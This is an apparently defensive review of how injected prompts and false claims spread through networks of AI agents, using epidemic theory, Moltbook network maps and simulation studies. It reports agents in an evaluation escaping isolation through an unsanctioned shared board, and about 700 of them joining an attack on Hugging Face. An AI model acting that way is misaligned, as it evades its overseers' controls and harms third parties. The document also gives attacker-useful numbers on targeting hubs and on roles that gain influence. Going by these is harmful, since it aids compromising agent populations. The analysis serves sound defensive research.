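In *The Contagion Tensor*, published later the same month, Liu (2026) audits his own measures and lists the network measure as having failed its comparison with chance (p = 0.59). He replaces it with the ratio of how far agents' outputs drift when they communicate to how far they drift in isolation, so a value of 1 means that communication makes no difference. When all agents had the same persona and exchanged text, the ratio was about 1.0 for both DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o mini. An earlier test with only five repetitions had given 3.3, which Liu attributes to noise.

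## When the vanishing threshold does not apply

The claim that a heavy-tailed network has no epidemic threshold applies to an infinite population with fixed, two-way channels, where a single contact can compromise an agent. Real groups of agents differ on every one of these points, and most of the differences restore a threshold, though often a low one. But if cleaned agents can be reinfected, the threshold also vanishes in networks that were considered safe under the original theory.

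### Finite populations

May and Lloyd (2001), in *Infection dynamics on scale-free networks*, established the finite-size threshold for an infection that leaves its victims immune. Its height depends on the largest hub. Suppose the degrees follow a power law with exponent 2.5 and run from m to K. Treating the degree as a continuous quantity, the mean square divided by the mean is

∫k^−0.5 dk / ∫k^−1.5 dk = (2√K − 2√m) / (2/√m − 2/√K) = √(mK)

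so the threshold is 1/√(mK). Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, put K at about the square root of the population size N for exponents up to 3. Much larger hubs don't fit a network whose channels join agents at random. Among 10,000 agents with 11 channels on average, two hubs with 1,000 channels each would have about nine channels to each other, and a pair of agents has room for only one.

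With K = √N, the threshold is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the population, so a population 16 times as large has half the threshold. The earlier thresholds of 0.053, 0.017 and 0.005, for largest degrees of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, therefore correspond to populations of 10,000, one million and 100 million. If all agents had the mean degree, the threshold would fall only from 0.115 to 0.096 over that range.

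Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, allowed larger hubs, with the largest degree K growing as N to the power of 2/3. The threshold then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of N. They describe the threshold for 10,000 individuals as close to an order of magnitude below that of a network with equal degrees, although their formula gives about a seventh of that network's threshold.

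They also studied a soft limit on degree, above which nodes quickly become rare. This may suit agents better, because context length and cost restrict how many others an agent can read. Their formula gives a threshold of about a tenth of the equal-degree value if the limit is 1,000 times the minimum degree, and about a third if it is 100 times.

In a finite population, every infection that allows recovery eventually dies out by chance, so the threshold has to be defined by how long infections last. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras place it between infections that die out quickly and those whose survival time grows exponentially with some power of N. Below the threshold, the average survival time is at most (ln N + 1)/(1 − τλ) average infection periods, where λ is the spectral radius, a bound that Pastor-Satorras and colleagues credit to Ganesh and others. For 10,000 agents at half the threshold,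 this bound is about 20 periods. At 90% of the threshold it is about 100, which could be a long time for agents that keep a planted text for weeks.

### Reinfection and immunity

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras showed that the standard formula is wrong to predict a threshold for exponents above 3 if recovered individuals can catch the infection again. As in the star, a hub with k channels and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other once τ exceeds 1/√k. In a larger network, the neighbours have other neighbours, so the hub and its surroundings become a lasting source of infection for everyone else. This can happen in any network whose largest hub grows with the population, even if the network isn't scale-free.

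A hub that becomes immune can catch the infection only once, and the standard formula then works well. The next table compares the thresholds with immunity and with reinfection for an exponent of 3.5, a minimum degree of 4 and a largest hub with K = 4 × N^0.4 channels. The reinfection thresholds are 1/√K.

| Population | Largest hub | Threshold if cleaned agents can catch it again | Threshold if cleaned agents are immune |
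|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 160 | 0.079 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.11 |
| 100,000,000 | about 6,300 | 0.013 | 0.11 |

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras tested both cases in simulated networks with an exponent of 4.5. With reinfection, they saw no sign of a threshold that stays fixed as the network grows. With immunity, the results fit a threshold of about 0.31 at every network size, while the rule for reinfection would have given a value between 0.06 and 0.11.

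Chatterjee and Durrett (2009), in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*, had already proved that the threshold with reinfection is zero for every exponent above 3. They call the agents with the most channels "stars", and a star is "lit" while enough of its neighbours are infected. A lit star tends to stay lit for a very long time. If it goes out, another lit star can relight it, because any two agents are only a few steps apart. The number of lit stars therefore tends to recover whenever it drops.

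The proof gives a strong guarantee only for very large hubs. Its bound on the chance that an infection on a star dies out early is 7e^(−τ²k/80), which drops below 1% only when τ²k is above about 524. At τ = 0.1, the hub needs more than 52,000 channels. In Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's simulations, hubs began to sustain an infection at around 1/τ² channels, or 100 at the same τ.

An outbreak can be small even when the threshold is zero. Chatterjee and Durrett showed that, for a degree exponent of 3.5, the infected share shrinks roughly as τ raised to a power between 2.5 and 4 when τ is small. Halving τ would cut the share by a factor of about 6 to 16.

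Which case applies to an agent depends on what its operator does after it has taken in a malicious text:

| Agent | After it takes in the text | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Has a lasting memory that nobody cleans | It stays compromised | There is none in any topology |
| Has a lasting memory that the operator cleans now and then | It can catch the text again, and each infection is long | Vanishes at any exponent as the largest hub grows |
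| Starts afresh after every task | It can catch the text again, but each infection is short | The same, but τ is much smaller |
| Gets a patch that blocks the text | It is immune | Vanishes only at exponents of 3 or below |

If each contact succeeds 5% of the time and the text stays in memory for 50 rounds, τ is 2.5 and almost any network is above its threshold. If a reset wipes the text after one round, τ is 0.05, and a hub needs more than 400 channels to sustain the infection with its neighbours. But the reset has to cover everything the agent reads when it restarts. Many of the infected agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues studied had saved the text in a file that shaped their own system prompt, so clearing the conversation would not have removed it.

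Patches can also wear off, because an attacker can reword the text. Epidemiologists model this as immunity that fades at a rate η, measured relative to the rate of recovery. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a result for this model, based on the standard approximation, that the threshold is the same as without immunity and the infected share is multiplied by η/(η + 1). If a patch works for nine times as long as an infection lasts, η is 1/9 and the infected share is a tenth of what it would be without immunity.

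When immunity does last, an outbreak can leave most of the hubs immune. *Quarantines as a Targeted Immunization Strategy* (Hoffmann, Jordan and Caramanis, 2021) models a complete halt in transmission, during which everyone infected becomes immune. If a fraction u of the individuals with one channel are still uninfected when the halt begins, the fraction of those with k channels is about u^k. In this model, for a network with an exponent of 3 and a minimum degree of 1, the best moment to halt is when u is 0.94. By then, about 6% of the individuals with one channel have caught the infection, compared with 46% of those with ten channels and 95% of those with 50. Fewer than 8% of the population are immune, but that is enough to prevent later outbreaks from taking off.

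On a platform full of agents, the equivalent would be to stop all messages for a while and patch every compromised agent. The operator would have to find them all, and the right time for the pause depends on the network. In another network with the same exponent, Hoffmann and colleagues put the immune share at up to 33%.

They also state that the threshold vanishes for exponents up to 3.4788, which conflicts with the limit of 3. The limit of 3 is very probably right, because by their own condition for an outbreak, 3.4788 is the exponent above which a network with a minimum degree of 1 is too fragmented for a large outbreak even if every contact succeeds.

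### One-way channels

In a directed network, a random channel leads to an agent in proportion to how many others it reads, and the agent passes the text on in proportion to how many read it. The threshold is therefore

mean in-degree / mean of (in-degree × out-degree)

Pastor-Satorras and colleagues give this formula for infections that confer immunity, and *Epidemic thresholds in directed complex networks* (2011) gives the same formula for infections that allow reinfection.

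For example, suppose the channels in the earlier population of 100 agents run one way, so that ten agents have 20 readers each and the other 90 have two. The threshold depends on how much the ten popular agents read:

| What the ten popular agents read | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 agents each | 0.087 |
| A number unrelated to how many readers they have | 0.263 |
| 2 agents each | 0.339 |
| Nobody | 0.500 |

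The threshold of 0.263 is the same as if every agent had 3.8 channels, so agents with many readers don't lower it unless they also read a lot. An agent that publishes a daily summary to thousands of readers but takes its input from two fixed sources is unlikely to pass on malicious content that starts elsewhere. It is still the worst place for an infection to start, because an attacker who compromises it directly reaches all its readers at once. The formula describes whether an infection can keep spreading and doesn't measure the damage done by the first step.

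In scale-free networks the difference is larger. In both *Percolation in Directed Scale-Free Networks* and *Directed extended-range percolation* (2026), the threshold is above zero when in-degree and out-degree are independent, and can vanish when they are strongly correlated. In the 2026 paper, a path between two trusted nodes may run through untrusted ones, much as a summariser may forward a text without obeying it.

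*Generalized percolation in random directed networks* shows that a vanishingly small fraction of two-way channels is enough to remove this protection and allow large-scale spread in a scale-free network. Each two-way channel raises both an agent's in-degree and its out-degree, which creates the correlation between them that makes spread easier. The agent with the daily summary would turn its one-way channels into two-way ones if it read its readers' replies.

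### Claims that need several sources

The epidemic formulas assume that each contact has the same chance of success, however many came before it. That is plausible for an injected instruction, which an agent either obeys or ignores on reading it. But persuasion often spreads through what sociologists call complex contagion, because a claim looks more credible when several sources make it.

In Duncan Watts's 2002 model, described by Pastor-Satorras and colleagues, an agent adopts an idea once a fixed fraction φ of its neighbours have adopted it. With φ = 0.1, one adopter can convert an agent with ten channels or fewer, while a hub with 100 channels needs ten adopters. If the channels are random and every agent has the same φ, one seed can start a large cascade only when the mean degree is between 1 and 1/φ. Raising the mean degree above 1/φ therefore protects the network, whereas extra channels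 help an infection spread.

Hubs are harder to convert than leaves only if the requirement is a fraction of an agent's neighbours. If an agent needs two sources, a hub with 100 channels will probably hear from two before an agent with three channels does, and a leaf never will because it has only one channel. Even so, a hub that needs two sources is much safer than one that needs a single contact. If five of its neighbours are compromised and each independently has a 10% chance of convincing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, but the chance that at least two do is only 8%.

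When agents adopt a claim only after hearing it from two sources, clusters of agents that share neighbours help it spread by supplying the second source. In a ring where each agent talks to the two nearest agents on either side, if A1 and A2 adopt a claim, A3 hears it from both. A4 then hears it from A2 and A3, and the claim travels all the way round. A channel from A1 to a distant agent gives that agent only one source, so the distant agent doesn't adopt the claim. Damon Centola and Michael Macy named this "the weakness of long ties" in 2007. Clustering doesn't always help, however. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that in one extension of Watts's model, it increased the size of cascades at intermediate mean degrees but reduced it when the mean degree was small or large.

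The experiments on language models provide some evidence for a fraction rule. With some models, the hub in Chataigner and colleagues' star network rarely became biased unless all four leaves were biased. Instructions and claims aren't always clearly distinct, though. The trading agents that Wang and Saxena tested sold everything after one fake headline, presumably because nothing they read contradicted it.

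Testing agents in pairs and triples could show which model applies. Dodds and Watts extended the threshold model in 2004 to agents that remember past exposures. Let P₁ be the probability that one exposure converts an agent and P₂ the probability that two do. In their version with reinfection, a claim behaves like an ordinary infection if P₁ is more than half of P₂. Otherwise, a small increase in transmission can make the share of adopters jump from zero to a large value. A claim with P₁ = 10% and P₂ = 15% would spread like a disease, while one with P₁ = 5% and P₂ = 30% could seem harmless in every small test and then spread widely through the network.

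### Clusters and changing contacts

When one contact is enough to compromise an agent, clustering tends to slow the spread because many messages go to agents that are already compromised. But clustering seldom restores a threshold in a scale-free network. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report that neither weak nor strong clustering restored one in the models they reviewed.

*Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2008) describes a scale-free network model whose threshold doesn't vanish. The model is highly clustered, its hubs mostly connect to agents with few channels, and paths between agents are long. The paper concludes that the degree distribution alone doesn't determine how an infection spreads. If cleaned agents could catch the infection again, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras's argument for a vanishing threshold would still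 apply to such a network, since its hubs also grow with its size.

Many networks consist of dense groups with a few channels between them, for example when agents work in teams. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues cite a study by Salathé and Jones in which strong group structure made outbreaks much smaller. In those networks, vaccinating the individuals who linked groups worked better than vaccinating those with the most contacts. An agent that belongs to two teams may therefore deserve more protection than one that talks to everybody in a single team.

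A limit on how many agents a compromised agent can reach per round affects the threshold more than clustering does. If it can message only one neighbour per round, a hub with k neighbours messages each with probability 1/k, so it infects no more agents per round than a leaf does. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report a nonzero threshold at any degree exponent in this case, and also when the limit is a larger fixed number. The limit applies to hubs that send direct messages one at a time, but not to hubs that post to a forum.

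Channels also open and close. If contacts change much faster than an infection spreads, hubs can't keep exchanging it with the same neighbours, and Castellano and Pastor-Satorras expect the threshold above exponent 3 to return. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a model in which each agent becomes active with its own probability a in each round and then contacts m others at random. The threshold is

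1 / (m × (⟨a⟩ + √⟨a²⟩))

If m is 1, a tenth of the agents are always active, and the rest are active in 10% of rounds, then ⟨a⟩ is 0.19, √⟨a²⟩ is 0.33, and the threshold is 1.92. Even if every contact caused transmission, an infection would have to last about two rounds to spread.

If an analyst collected the contacts over 30 rounds and treated them as a fixed network, the busy agents would appear to have about 36 channels each and the others about nine. The usual formula would then give a threshold of 0.058, which is 33 times too low, because it treats a channel that the agents used once as open in every round. This mistake is easy to make with message logs from agent platforms.

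Agents may also drop contacts that seem compromised. In a 2006 model, healthy individuals cut their channels to infected ones and connected to other healthy ones instead. This raised the threshold a lot, but above it there was a range of infection rates at which a small outbreak died out and a large one persisted. A defence that removes channels might therefore pass a test that starts with one compromised agent but fail when an attacker starts with many.

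Deleting compromised agents doesn't guarantee a threshold either. Demirel and Gross (2012), in *Absence of epidemic thresholds in a growing adaptive network*, simulated a network in which infected individuals disappear and newcomers prefer to connect to individuals who already have many connections. The infection removed the hubs, so the degree distribution lost its heavy tail and its variance became finite. The threshold still didn't return in an infinite population. If the infection nearly dies out, new hubs form as newcomers join, and the few remaining cases can spread again. In a finite population, the last case may disappear before that happens.

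### Whether real networks are scale-free

Much of this theory assumes a power-law degree distribution, which may be less common than the early papers suggested. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested nearly 1,000 networks from biology, technology, transport and social life. They found strong evidence for a power law in few of them, and a log-normal distribution fitted most of them as well or better. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

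A log-normal degree distribution has a finite mean square, so the standard formula gives a threshold above zero however large the population becomes. A heavy tail can still make the threshold low, whatever its exact shape. For a log-normal distribution, the threshold is 1 divided by the mean times e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the degree. With a mean of 8.68 channels and σ = 1, the threshold is 0.042, lower than the 0.053 for 10,000 agents with power-law degrees and the same mean. The exact shape matters even less when cleaned agents can catch the infection again, because the threshold then vanishes in any network whose largest degree keeps growing.

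The shape of the degree distribution becomes important when someone extrapolates from a sample to a much larger population. With ten million agents, the log-normal distribution would still give a threshold of 0.042, and its largest hub would have about 1,000 channels. A power law with exponent 2.5, a minimum degree of 4 and hubs limited to √N channels would allow hubs of up to about 3,200 channels and give a threshold of 0.009.

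## How connected real agent populations are

Agent populations outside the laboratory have hubs. Most of the evidence comes from Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum meant for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Four teams mapped who replied to whom in its first twelve days and found that the typical account had a handful of contacts, while a few had hundreds or thousands. It is harder to tell whether those hubs could sustain an outbreak. A reply doesn't always mean that one agent read another, the prominent accounts change from day to day, and people may have written some of the posts.

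### Four maps of one forum

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) mapped Moltbook's first 3.5 days. Three other maps followed within days: *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026), *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026). In all four maps, an arrow runs from the agent that commented to the agent it answered. Reciprocity in the table is the share of arrows with a matching arrow in the other direction.

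| Map | Data up to | Replies counted | Agents | Connections | Reciprocity | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | Comments on posts and on other comments | 5,981 | 70,145 arrows | 19.7% | 2.91 |
| Hou and Ji | 2 February | The same | 17,417 | 161,320 arrows | – | – |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 4 February | The same, under English posts | 22,021 | 209,504 arrows | 12.9% | 2.39 |
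| Price and colleagues | 8 February | Comments on posts only, at most 100 per post | 14,067 | 108,512 pairs | 1.0% | – |

Much of the gap in reciprocity probably comes from the third column. If an author answers a comment under its own post, the first three maps record an arrow back, but Price and colleagues' map doesn't. The limit of 100 comments per post also hides many connections of the busiest accounts. The account eudaemon_0 ranks first for influence in the last two maps. Li, Ma and colleagues found that it had received replies from 1,244 agents and replied to 2,368. Price and colleagues counted 423 and 401, although their data run four days longer.

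Malicious content in a post travels from the author to the agents that read it, opposite to the direction of the arrows. An agent's in-degree in these papers is therefore the number of agents that have read its posts and replied. In Holtz's map, the median agent had received replies from six others and had replied to only one. A small number of accounts wrote a large share of all the replies. Hou and Ji also found heavy tails in both directions, with the broader tail among the accounts that comment. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all connections.

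Holtz's average path length of 2.91 ignores the direction of the links. Only a fifth of the links are reciprocated, so anything that can move only from author to commenter would have to travel further on average.

### Activity is not degree

Holtz also reports a power law with an exponent of 1.70, which is easy to mistake for the exponent of the degree distribution. It describes activity, the number of posts and comments that each agent wrote. An agent that writes 500 comments under one author's posts has an activity of 500 and one contact. An agent that writes ten comments to ten authors has an activity of ten and ten contacts. Replies that an agent receives don't count towards its activity at all. (The paper gives 1.70 a second time, for how often agents used different words, which has nothing to do with the network either.)

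The mistake would have a large effect on the epidemic threshold. For degrees between 1 and 1,000, the standard formula for two-way channels gives a threshold of about 0.004 with an exponent of 1.70 and 0.032, eight times as high, with an exponent of 2.5.

Even for a single quantity, the shape of the tail can depend on the period studied. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than eight months of Moltbook and about 185,000 active agents. During the launch, the number of comments per post fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2.0, but over the whole period a log-normal distribution or a power law with a cut-off fitted better. Comments per post aren't degrees either, but the change is a reason not to extrapolate from the launch, when all four maps were made. The number of agents active each week has since fallen to less than a tenth of its peak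 of about 124,000.

### How low the threshold could be

Li, Ma and colleagues list the incoming and outgoing connections of their ten most influential agents, which is enough for a rough estimate of the threshold. The formula for directed networks multiplies each agent's in-degree by its out-degree, so swapping the two directions doesn't change the result. For these ten agents, the products add up to 3.82 million. Dividing by the network's 209,504 directed connections gives 18.3, and the other 22,011 agents can only add to that, so the threshold is at most 1/18.3, or 0.055. If every agent had the average of 9.5 connections each way, the threshold would be 0.105.

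One account, Eudaemon_0, contributes 14.1 of the estimated 18.3 because it both attracts and writes many replies. Most of the others do mainly one or the other. SelfOrigin, for example, received replies from 752 agents and replied to two. Price and colleagues found no overlap between the 20 accounts that scored highest for attracting comments and the 20 that scored highest for writing them.

The estimate also assumes that authors never read the comments under their posts. An author that does can be infected by a commenter without replying, so low reciprocity in replies doesn't prove that the channels run one way. If every author reads its comments, each arrow is a two-way channel. The most connected account in Li, Ma and colleagues' map has 16,879 incoming and outgoing arrows in total, so it has at least 8,440 different neighbours. If cleaned agents can be reinfected, this hub and its neighbours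 are enough to lower the threshold to 1/√8,440, or about 0.011.

Other factors raise the threshold. In both figures, a single reply counts as a channel that stays open, and some commenters may read nothing. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others and that seven templates made up 16.1% of the total. A script that pastes the same text under thousands of posts can spread an injected instruction but can't be infected by one.

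Agents also seem to change very little after replying to a post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts moved no closer in meaning to the one it had commented on, and the change was about the same when measured against a random post from the same day. This suggests that topics and opinions rarely spread this way. It is weaker evidence about injected instructions, because a few agents obeying one would barely change the average.

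### Hubs that don't last

Li, Li and Zhou also drew a separate map for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank, a score that gives more weight to replies from agents that themselves receive many. They cut each day's list at the largest drop in score and called the agents above the cut supernodes. There were always fewer than ten, but that number doesn't mean much, because the largest drop in a very unequal list tends to be near the top. The supernodes were different agents on different days, which is more informative. The share of the total score held by the top agents also fell sharply after the first few days.

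The two maps in which eudaemon_0 comes first count all replies since the launch, so they don't necessarily conflict with this. An account that was popular in the first week stays near the top of a running total long after others have stopped replying to it.

The difference matters most for content that stays in an agent's memory. Suppose an agent keeps a planted text for 30 days, with 1,000 readers on one day and five on each of the others. It averages 38 readers a day, far fewer than a permanent hub. An attacker who compromises it on its busiest day still reaches 1,000 agents at once, but the agent is unlikely to keep reinfecting the same neighbours, and a low threshold under reinfection depends on that repeated contact.

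De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in proportion to a post's age, and that most posts stop attracting any within a few hours. Long discussions also get wider instead of deeper. Among posts with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies typically had three steps, however many comments there were. Malicious content that needs several relays would therefore have to move from post to post, and many accounts don't stay long enough to relay it. Price and colleagues found that 46.3% of accounts acted exactly once, though some of these may have kept reading without writing anything.

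### People behind the accounts

Moltbook had 1.5 million registered agents, but about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 each, according to an investigation by the security company Wiz that De Marzo and colleagues cite. The platform could not check whether an agent or a person was behind an account. Hou and Ji call Moltbook a hybrid system of people and AI because people write the agents' prompts and goals.

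An injected instruction stops spreading when it reaches an account that a person writes for, because the person may repeat a false claim but won't obey a command hidden in a post. If people ran a random half of the accounts, the threshold for spread would double. If they ran the busiest ones, the effect would be much larger. Without eudaemon_0, the ten agents' contribution drops from 18.3 to 4.2. Nobody can tell from public data how much of the text posted by such an account was written by the agent rather than a person.

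Shared ownership could help an attacker, because one person's 88 agents may well use the same model and similar prompts, and so have the same weaknesses. All the agents in De Marzo and colleagues' data also run on the same open-source software, OpenClaw.

### Two-way links on the Pilot Protocol

A second live network avoids some of these problems. The Pilot Protocol lets agents exchange encrypted messages only after both have agreed to trust each other, so every channel runs both ways. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) mapped the trust links among its 626 agents on 11 February 2026. Excluding agents' links to themselves, there were 1,567 links, an average of 5.01 per agent when each link is counted for both agents it connects. The best-connected agent had 39 by the registry's count. The tail of the distribution of links per agent looked like a power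 law with an exponent of about 2.1 and a cut-off, but Calin considers the network too small to call scale-free.

The published counts give the threshold without a fitted exponent. An agent with k links is the centre of k(k − 1)/2 connected triples, each made up of the agent and two of its neighbours. Calin reports 13,168 triples. He calls them open, but his clustering figure of 0.384 comes out only if they are all the triples in the network. The squared degrees then add up to

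2 × 13,168 + 2 × 1,567 = 29,470

and the degrees themselves to 3,134, so the threshold is 3,134/29,470, or 0.106. With equal degrees it would be 0.200. The hubs in this small network roughly halve the threshold, although its strong clustering probably raises it again somewhat.

An outbreak above the threshold would still miss many agents, because only 412 of the 626 belong to the largest connected group and 66 have no links to any other agent.

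Calin writes that agents found and installed the protocol without human help. He lists the protocol's own description among his earlier work, so he has an interest in showing that agents chose to join it. But agents tended to trust others that had registered at about the same time, and 401 had set up a trust link with themselves, which he thinks may come from automated set-up scripts. Some of this network may therefore reflect how a script assigned contacts. Since the messages are encrypted, a link shows only that two agents may talk.

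### Agents that choose their own collaborators

Experiments can show what agents do when they choose their own contacts. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a test with 100 agents, although in its protocol the network starts with four and grows over 100 steps. The agents are of two types, which differ in model or in role. At each step, a program adds a new agent or picks existing ones and proposes pairs. One agent in each pair writes a message to win the other over, and the other decides how much to devote to the connection in tokens, extra rounds of conversation and reasoning effort.

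The types developed lasting differences in centrality. When they differed only in model, the stronger model usually became more central, as GPT-4.1 did against GPT-4.1 mini. When they differed in role, agents that explained answers became more central than agents that checked them, and agents that argued for a claim became more central than agents that argued against it, even when the checkers and opponents ran on the stronger model. An attacker who can write an agent's prompt might therefore gain channels by making it an explainer or advocate, without using a stronger model.

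Part of the effect is built into the program, which proposes agents from a type more often if that type already communicates more, so any early lead tends to grow. The agents do determine which type gets the lead. Within a type, the program picks agents at random, so the rule doesn't favour individual hubs. The result is therefore better evidence for a privileged class of agents than for a heavy tail. The proof that the gaps last also assumes that the process has a single stable outcome.

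Zhang and Krishnamurthy then froze the networks and ran five rounds of communication on 50 questions. They report that false claims from central agents reached a larger share of the network, while those from peripheral agents often didn't spread. They plot a slightly different comparison, between networks whose central type of agent is reliable and networks whose central type is not. False answers became more common only when the central type was unreliable. Weakening the channels from the central type to the other helped slightly in those networks but did harm where the central type was reliable.

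Who connects to whom may also be partly predictable. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with personas and memories wrote to each other freely on three simulated platforms. When the researchers ran the same world again, some of the same pairs formed more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. Personality similarity mostly didn't predict which pairs would last.

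### A board between isolated agents

Agents can also create channels that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned shared board, about 58 per agent. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

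On paper, this network had no channels through which anything could spread between agents, but the board could have made it fully connected. If every agent had read every message, each would have had 1,199 readers, and by the forum calculation a self-replicating prompt could have kept spreading with a transmission probability of 0.083%. The number of agents that joined the attack, 700, doesn't measure this kind of spread, because all the agents were taking part in the same evaluation and some might have joined without the board. A map of a deployed system should include every place that one agent can write to and another can read, even if the agents have no direct channel.

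## Experiments on agent populations with hubs

Moltbook has hubs, but nobody controls who connects to whom there, so it can't show how much difference the hubs make. Several studies from 2026 built or simulated networks with well-connected agents and tracked how a rival convention, a shared post, false claims or a self-replicating prompt spread through them. Hubs usually made spread easier, and an attacker who controlled the hubs needed far fewer agents. The theory's central prediction is that the epidemic threshold falls as the network grows, but no study has yet shown this with live agents.

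### Overturning a convention

A convention is a choice that works because everyone makes it, such as a shared name or file format. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. Its agents play the naming game, in which two agents each choose one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions and gets no reward for agreement across the whole population. The agents played the game with 11 pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short".

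The populations ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, so calling a language model for every choice would have been too expensive. Passaro and colleagues instead drew each choice at random, according to probabilities from an earlier study. An agent with two words and five remembered interactions can be in only 1,365 memory states, and the earlier study had recorded how likely Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 were to choose each word in each state. It had also checked the method against games with live models. The simulated agents therefore respond to a memory as the model would, but they can't notice that one partner never changes its choice.

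The researchers compared four networks. One was fully connected, so any two agents could meet. In another, every agent had exactly four channels. The other two had power-law degree distributions with a minimum of four channels per agent. One of these had an exponent of 5, which makes large hubs very rare, and the other had an exponent of 2.5. With 10,000 agents, the network with exponent 2.5 has degrees from 4 to 100, as in the earlier worked example, which had an epidemic threshold of 0.053.

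In the attack, 10,000 agents initially agreed on one word, and some committed agents always used the other. The critical share is the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives its median across all models and word pairs and both directions of change. The last column is calculated from the degree distributions.

| Network | Committed agents placed on | Critical share of agents | Their share of all channel ends |
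|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 2.5 | Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Exponent 2.5 | Random agents | 16.0% | 16% |
| Exponent 2.5 | Agents with the fewest channels | 34.9% | 17% |
| Exponent 5 | Hubs | 6.4% | 13% |
| Exponent 5 | Random agents | 12.8% | 13% |
| Exponent 5 | Agents with the fewest channels | 15.4% | 13% |

On the most unequal network, an attacker needed to control about 3% of the agents if they were the hubs, 16% if they were chosen at random and 35% if they were the agents with the fewest channels. In every condition tested, hubs were at least as good a choice for the attacker as random agents.

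In this experiment, hubs seem to be powerful mainly because they talk more. Within each network, the committed agents needed about the same share of channel ends wherever they were, as the last column shows. The program picks a channel at random and lets the two agents on it play, so an agent's share of channel ends is also its share of the conversations. A hub with 50 channels plays more than 12 times as often as an agent with four.

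If each agent started the same number of conversations instead, other agents would still often pick a hub, but the hub's advantage would be smaller. By the same calculation, the critical share for hubs would then be about 6% rather than 2.6%. Passaro and colleagues tried this rule when they measured how fast populations agree, but they don't report how it changes the critical share.

### Conventions that are hard or easy to overturn

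The critical share varies widely between conventions, which the medians don't show. The mean critical share for hubs on the most unequal network is 9.0%, more than three times the median, because a few conventions are very hard to change. For three word pairs, a QwQ population that had settled on one of the words switched only when at least 97.7% of its agents were committed to the other. Two of Llama's conventions, by contrast, collapsed with no attacker present.

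Networks were also easier to overturn than well-mixed populations in most cases. The next table gives median critical shares for randomly placed committed agents. The "preferred" word is the one a fully connected population tends to settle on by itself.

| Model | Word the population starts with | Four channels each | Exponent 2.5 | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
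| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8% | 21.1% | 28.8% |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2% | 18.6% | 26.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Preferred | 42.2% | 37.1% | 43.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Other | 7.0% | 14.1% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Preferred | 30.7% | 25.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Other | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A test on a fully connected group would overstate the population's robustness by up to a factor of three for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and for QwQ's less preferred words. It would understate robustness for Llama's preferred words, while QwQ's preferred words show no clear trend. Llama's less preferred words are so fragile that between one and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn them in six of nine pairs, so the network made no measurable difference.

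In the five cases that follow the main pattern, the network with hubs was harder to overturn than the network in which each agent has four channels, so an attacker who can't choose its position gains nothing from the hubs in those cases. However, agents in the network with hubs have more than twice as many channels on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hubs.

Even without an attacker, the network's structure sometimes determined which word agents settled on. GPT-4o agents in a fully connected population of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he", while 95% of populations with four channels per agent settled on "he". The preference between "tall" and "short" also reversed. These reversals grew stronger with population size, so they aren't an effect of small populations. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed in the fully connected populations,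 but always did in the two networks without large hubs. Reshuffling every agent's neighbours before each interaction eliminated that agreement.

### Why a critical share is not an epidemic threshold

An epidemic threshold is the transmission strength above which one compromised agent can start a large outbreak. A critical share is the proportion of attackers needed to change what the population agrees on. In the naming game, the models' responses determine how strongly attackers influence other agents. One committed agent among 10,000 usually fails to replace the old word because the others keep confirming it to each other.

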